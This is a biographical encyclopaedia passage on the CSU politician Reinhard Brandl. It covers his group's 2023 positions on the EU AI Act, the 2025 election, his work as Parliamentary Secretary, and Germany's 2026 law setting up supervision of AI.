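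The coalition disagreed with the group about research, rights and the environment. Parsa Marvi (SPD) objected to wider research exemptions, arguing that OpenAI had also begun as a non-profit research organisation and now dominated the market. Rößner defended the fundamental-rights assessment by citing the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which she said AI had led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. The example supports her case because the harm came from how a public authority used a system. She also criticised the group for wanting to drop environmental requirements and compared ChatGPT's electricity use with that of the city of Oldenburg. Jarzombek asked whether she wanted to switch off Oldenburg or ChatGPT, and suggested restarting Germany's last three nuclear power stations.

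### Rejection in committee and the final law

On 15 November 2023 the Digital Committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The SPD, the Greens, the FDP and The Left voted against the motion, the CDU/CSU voted for it and the AfD abstained. The three other committees involved voted the same way, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023).

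Kemmer was the CDU/CSU group's rapporteur on the motion. The committee's report does not name individual speakers, but the group's argument closely followed Brandl's October speech, including its percentages and its question of how more models could come from Europe. The Greens repeated Brantner's objection about enforcement, and the report records no answer. They also criticised the CDU/CSU for leaving out biometric mass surveillance. The FDP considered many of the points important but thought civil rights received far too little attention.

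The CDU/CSU also noted press reports that Germany had joined France in opposing stricter rules for foundation models. The two governments failed to prevent such rules. The EU institutions reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act as adopted in 2024, before later amendments, requires technical documentation from most developers of general-purpose models. It exempts many open-source models from this requirement but applies copyright duties to all developers, and it adds further duties for the most powerful models. These further duties resemble the group's idea of a size threshold, but the Act does not include the group's proposed exemption for all smaller developers.

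The group's other demands had mixed results. The final definition of AI still covers some logic-based systems, though it leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. The fundamental-rights assessment survived in a narrower form, mainly for public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that assess individual customers. The EU set up an AI Office inside the Commission to supervise general-purpose models and left most other systems to national authorities. This avoided a large new agency, but it kept the division among national regulators that the group had blamed for uneven enforcement of the GDPR.

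Brandl remained spokesperson until the parliamentary term ended in 2025. Ralph Brinkhaus, a CDU member and former leader of the CDU/CSU group, succeeded him. According to *CV Ralph Brinkhaus* (2025), the working group he took over deals with digital policy and the modernisation of the state.

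## Parliamentary Secretary of the CSU members since 2025

### The 2025 election

The coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP collapsed in November 2024, and Germany voted in February 2025, seven months early. Brandl won Ingolstadt for the fifth time, with 47.1 per cent of first votes. Lukas Rehm of the AfD came second with 20.1 per cent, according to the Federal Returning Officer. Brandl's 27-point lead was comfortable, but the AfD had more than doubled its share of first votes since 2021, when a Social Democrat came second with 13.9 per cent.

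In 2025 Brandl was 6.8 points ahead of the CSU's list, down from 10.3 points in 2021. His own share rose by 2.2 points, so the lead probably shrank because fewer voters of other parties split their votes, rather than because he had become less popular. In Ingolstadt, the SPD and FDP lists together ran almost eight points ahead of those parties' candidates in 2021, but only one point ahead in 2025.

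The CSU's list also did better in Ingolstadt than in Bavaria as a whole, winning 40.3 per cent of second votes compared with 37.2 per cent statewide. The party reached 40 per cent or more in only 11 of the 47 Bavarian constituencies, according to the state's election results page *CSU* (2025).

For the first time, winning a constituency did not guarantee a seat in the Bundestag. Under the old law, a party that won more constituencies than its second votes justified kept the extra seats, and the other parties received additional ones to restore the balance. By 2021, the Bundestag had grown to 736 members as a result. A reform in 2023 fixed the number at 630 and abolished the extra seats. Second votes now determine how many seats a party gets in each state, and its constituency winners take them in order of their first-vote share. If there are more winners than seats, those with the lowest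 shares do not get one.

The rule particularly disadvantages the CSU because the party wins nearly all of Bavaria's constituencies with well under half of the vote. The party challenged the reform, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld this part of it in July 2024. In 2025 the CSU won all 47 constituencies but was entitled to only 44 seats. Its candidate in Munich South came first with 30.4 per cent but did not receive a seat, as the encyclopaedia entry *Munich South (electoral district)* explains. Sebastian Brehm, the sitting member for Nuremberg North, lost his seat in the same way.

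Brandl's seat was never in danger, since his share of first votes was the third highest in Bavaria. But under the reform, even a CSU candidate who is certain to beat the other parties now competes with party colleagues in other constituencies, so the candidate's share of first votes still matters.

### Managing a narrow majority

On 5 May 2025 the CSU members elected Brandl Parliamentary Secretary of their regional group. He succeeded Alexander Hoffmann, who became the group's chair. Hoffmann replaced Alexander Dobrindt, who became interior minister in the government of the CDU/CSU and the SPD under Friedrich Merz.

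After four years of arguing about the content of policy, Brandl now mainly deals with procedure. The Parliamentary Secretaries of all the groups negotiate what the Bundestag will debate, when and for how long. Each then divides the group's speaking time among its members and makes sure enough of them are present for votes. The Secretary of the CSU members does this for one part of a joint group, and must ensure that CSU members get their share of speeches and that their objections to a bill come up before it reaches the chamber.

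A few dissenters or absences matter more to a governing coalition than to an opposition group, which loses most votes anyway. The CDU/CSU and the SPD had 328 of the 630 seats after the election, 12 more than the 316 needed for a majority of all members. If everyone attends and 13 coalition members vote with the opposition, the vote is tied and the bill fails. The coalition therefore has no majority without the 44 CSU members. Brandl cannot order them to vote with the coalition, because the constitution leaves members free to follow their conscience, so he has to find out early who is unhappy and persuade them or get the bill changed.

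The chancellor election on 6 May, the day after Brandl's own election, showed how much depends on this work. Merz received 310 votes in the first ballot, six too few, although the coalition had 328 members. No chancellor candidate had failed in the first ballot before. Because the ballot was secret, the party managers could not know who had withheld their votes. Holding a second ballot on the same day required a two-thirds majority to shorten the usual deadlines, so the coalition needed the support of the Greens and The Left. Both agreed, and Merz won the second ballot with 325 votes.

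The coalition failed again in July 2025, when it took the election of three constitutional judges off the agenda because the CDU/CSU leadership could not guarantee its members' votes for one of the SPD's nominees. The parliamentary group's leader and its First Parliamentary Secretary are primarily responsible for the votes of the whole group, so it would be unfair to blame Brandl for either episode.

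Both of those offices changed hands in 2026. Jens Spahn resigned as leader in July, and within days the CDU and CSU agreed on Thorsten Frei as his successor, according to Abendzeitung's *Frei soll Spahn als Unionsfraktionschef folgen* (2026). The group then elected Catarina dos Santos-Wintz as First Parliamentary Secretary and Frederik Bouffier as a Parliamentary Secretary (*Catarina dos Santos-Wintz zur Ersten Parlamentarischen Geschäftsführerin gewählt*, 2026). *Dos Santos-Wintz übernimmt Schlüsselrolle in Unionsfraktion* (Hülsmeier, 2026) describes her office as the second most important in the group. Dos Santos-Wintz and Bouffier belong to the CDU, and there is no sign that Brandl's post changed hands before December 2026.

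### Council of Elders and Joint Committee

Brandl also sits on the Council of Elders (Ältestenrat), which consists of the Bundestag's president, its vice-presidents and 23 other members, many of them Parliamentary Secretaries. The parliamentary groups use the council to settle the timetable for the coming weeks. They set the agenda by agreement, without formal votes, and if they cannot agree, the full Bundestag decides.

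The council also decides on internal matters such as the use of rooms and drafts parliament's own budget, which then goes to the Budget Committee. This budget work resembles Brandl's earlier work as a rapporteur, though the sums are far smaller than those in the defence budget.

His other seat is on the Joint Committee (Gemeinsamer Ausschuss), an emergency parliament for wartime. It has 48 members, 32 from the Bundestag and 16 from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. If Germany is under armed attack and the Bundestag cannot meet in time, the committee can take over the powers of both chambers. It must first establish by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast that the Bundestag cannot act, and it may not change the constitution. In peacetime the government must inform it of its plans for a state of defence. Germany has never needed the committee. Members of the government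 cannot belong to it, and the parliamentary groups usually send senior people. Ralph Brinkhaus, for example, lists a seat on it from 2021 to 2025.

### Party and outside roles

Brandl has stayed involved in digital policy through his party as chair of CSUnet, the CSU's working group on internet policy. The group dates from September 2011 and was first chaired by Dorothee Bär, according to the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung. It develops positions for the party and has no formal role in the Bundestag. Brandl has also been a member of the party executive, on which Hoffmann has a vote as chair of the regional group, according to the CSU's filing with the Bundeswahlleiterin.

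Besides his posts at the Gesellschaft für Sicherheitspolitik and the nuclear waste fund, he has taken on the following outside roles:

| Body | Brandl's role | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| AININ, Ingolstadt | Chair of the supervisory board | Alliance of universities and other partners for research on AI and related technology |
| Foundation behind the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt | Trustee since 2025 | Runs and helps to finance the university |
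| Federal Network Agency | Alternate member of the advisory board from 2022 | Regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways |
| Stiftung Datenschutz | Member of the advisory board from 2022 | Federal foundation that informs the public and companies about data protection |
| German Federal Film Board | Alternate member of the supervisory board from 2018 | Collects levies from the film industry and funds German films |
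| Bundesverband eMobilität | Member of the parliamentary advisory board | Trade association for electric vehicles |

The first two connect Brandl with research in his region. AININ's supervisory board oversees the managers and does not direct the research. The e-mobility association is the most political of the six, since it represents companies with an interest in legislation. The carmaker Audi is based in Ingolstadt, so Brandl would have reason to follow the subject anyway.

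The Federal Network Agency's advisory board proposes the agency's president and vice-presidents to the government, which gives it more influence than its name implies. Its members come in equal numbers from the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, and an alternate attends when a full member is absent. Bundestag appointments last one parliamentary term, so Brandl's February 2022 appointment needed renewal after the 2025 election. The agency has since also become Germany's main supervisor of AI.

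### Digital policy under Brinkhaus

Brinkhaus now leads the group's digital work in Brandl's place. On 3 June 2025 the group elected Franziska Hoppermann as Brinkhaus's deputy in the working group, with 165 of 179 votes, according to the list *Ergebnisse der Wahlen vom 3. Juni 2025* (2025). The CSU still has a prominent digital politician in the Bundestag, Hansjörg Durz, who chairs the committee for digital affairs and state modernisation.

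The new government also created the digital ministry that the group had demanded in 2022. The ministry took the lead on the German law needed to apply the AI Act, ending the division of responsibility between the justice and economics ministries that Brandl had criticised in 2023. It has its own section of the federal budget, which will pay for the Federal Network Agency's new work on AI.

The AI Act required every member state to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany missed this deadline even though one ministry was in charge. The government sent its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026), to parliament in March 2026. The early election and the change of government explain part of the delay, but it was still awkward for the CDU/CSU, which had accused the previous government of missing deadlines on the same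 Act.

### Who supervises AI in Germany

The bill makes the Federal Network Agency responsible for supervising AI systems unless it names another authority. It names quite a few:

- Authorities that already check products such as machines or toys also check the AI in them.
- The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in most regulated financial business.
- The 16 states supervise AI that their own public bodies use, and most AI that media companies use for journalism and advertising.
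- An independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency deals with high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control and the courts.

Under a special arrangement for the federal tax administration, the agency needs the finance ministry's consent to act if it suspects that a tax authority is breaking the rules. If the two cannot agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which would then be judging an authority within its own administration.

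The government estimates the annual cost to public administration at 49 million euros. About 33 million of that falls on the states and municipalities, which suggests that the central authority is less central than its name implies. The Federal Network Agency gets 43 posts.

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) sets out the Digital Committee's changes, which were meant to coordinate this system. They create a committee of federal and state authorities and have the agency offer training and recommendations so that officials apply the Act in the same way. The government must review the structure after 18 months, and after three years it must also ask companies how practical they find it. The Digital Committee adopted the bill on 10 June 2026 with the votes of the CDU/CSU and the SPD, against the AfD and the Greens, while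 The Left abstained. In an accompanying resolution, it described a "one-stop shop" as a goal still to pursue, which implies that the law does not provide one.

The Bundestag passed the law that month. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry association, welcomed it as a pragmatic step but warned that without binding coordination Germany could end up with 16 different interpretations. Recommendations and a joint committee are fairly weak tools against that, because a state authority can ignore them.

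### Which of the 2023 demands succeeded?

The group's demands on the AI Act fared as follows, judged by the Act as adopted in 2024 and the German law:

| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Remove the environment from the test for high-risk systems | Met: the test refers to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| No large authority in Brussels | Largely met: the AI Office is part of the Commission |
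| Limit the definition of AI to machine learning | Partly met: some logic-based systems remain |
| Documentation only from very large developers of foundation models | Partly met: most developers have duties, the most powerful models have more |
| Wider exemptions for research and testing | Partly met: the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions |
| Treat educational software as high-risk only if it decides on admission | Not met: software that grades pupils or watches for cheating in exams also counts |
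| Delete the fundamental-rights assessment | Not met, but fewer organisations have to carry it out |
| The same interpretation and enforcement everywhere | Open, and doubtful even within Germany |

The record is respectable for an opposition group whose motion the Bundestag rejected, but the motion did not necessarily cause these results. Several governments and industry associations wanted similar changes, and the EU institutions made the decisions.

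Brandl's documented role is his work as spokesperson, especially his speech of October 2023. Marvin Schulz, not Brandl, was the CDU/CSU rapporteur on the German law, and the committee's report does not credit Brandl with any of the changes. As Parliamentary Secretary, Brandl would have helped organise the CSU's votes for the law, as for any other coalition bill.

The EU then postponed the part of the Act that had worried Brandl most. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days before that date, moved the start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were not ready.

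The group's main demands in 2023 did not include a delay. But the delay addresses Brandl's complaint that German AI companies could not tell how much work the conformity checks would involve, provided the standards arrive well before the new dates. The checks remain, and a small company that has already paid to prepare for August 2026 gains little from the extra time.
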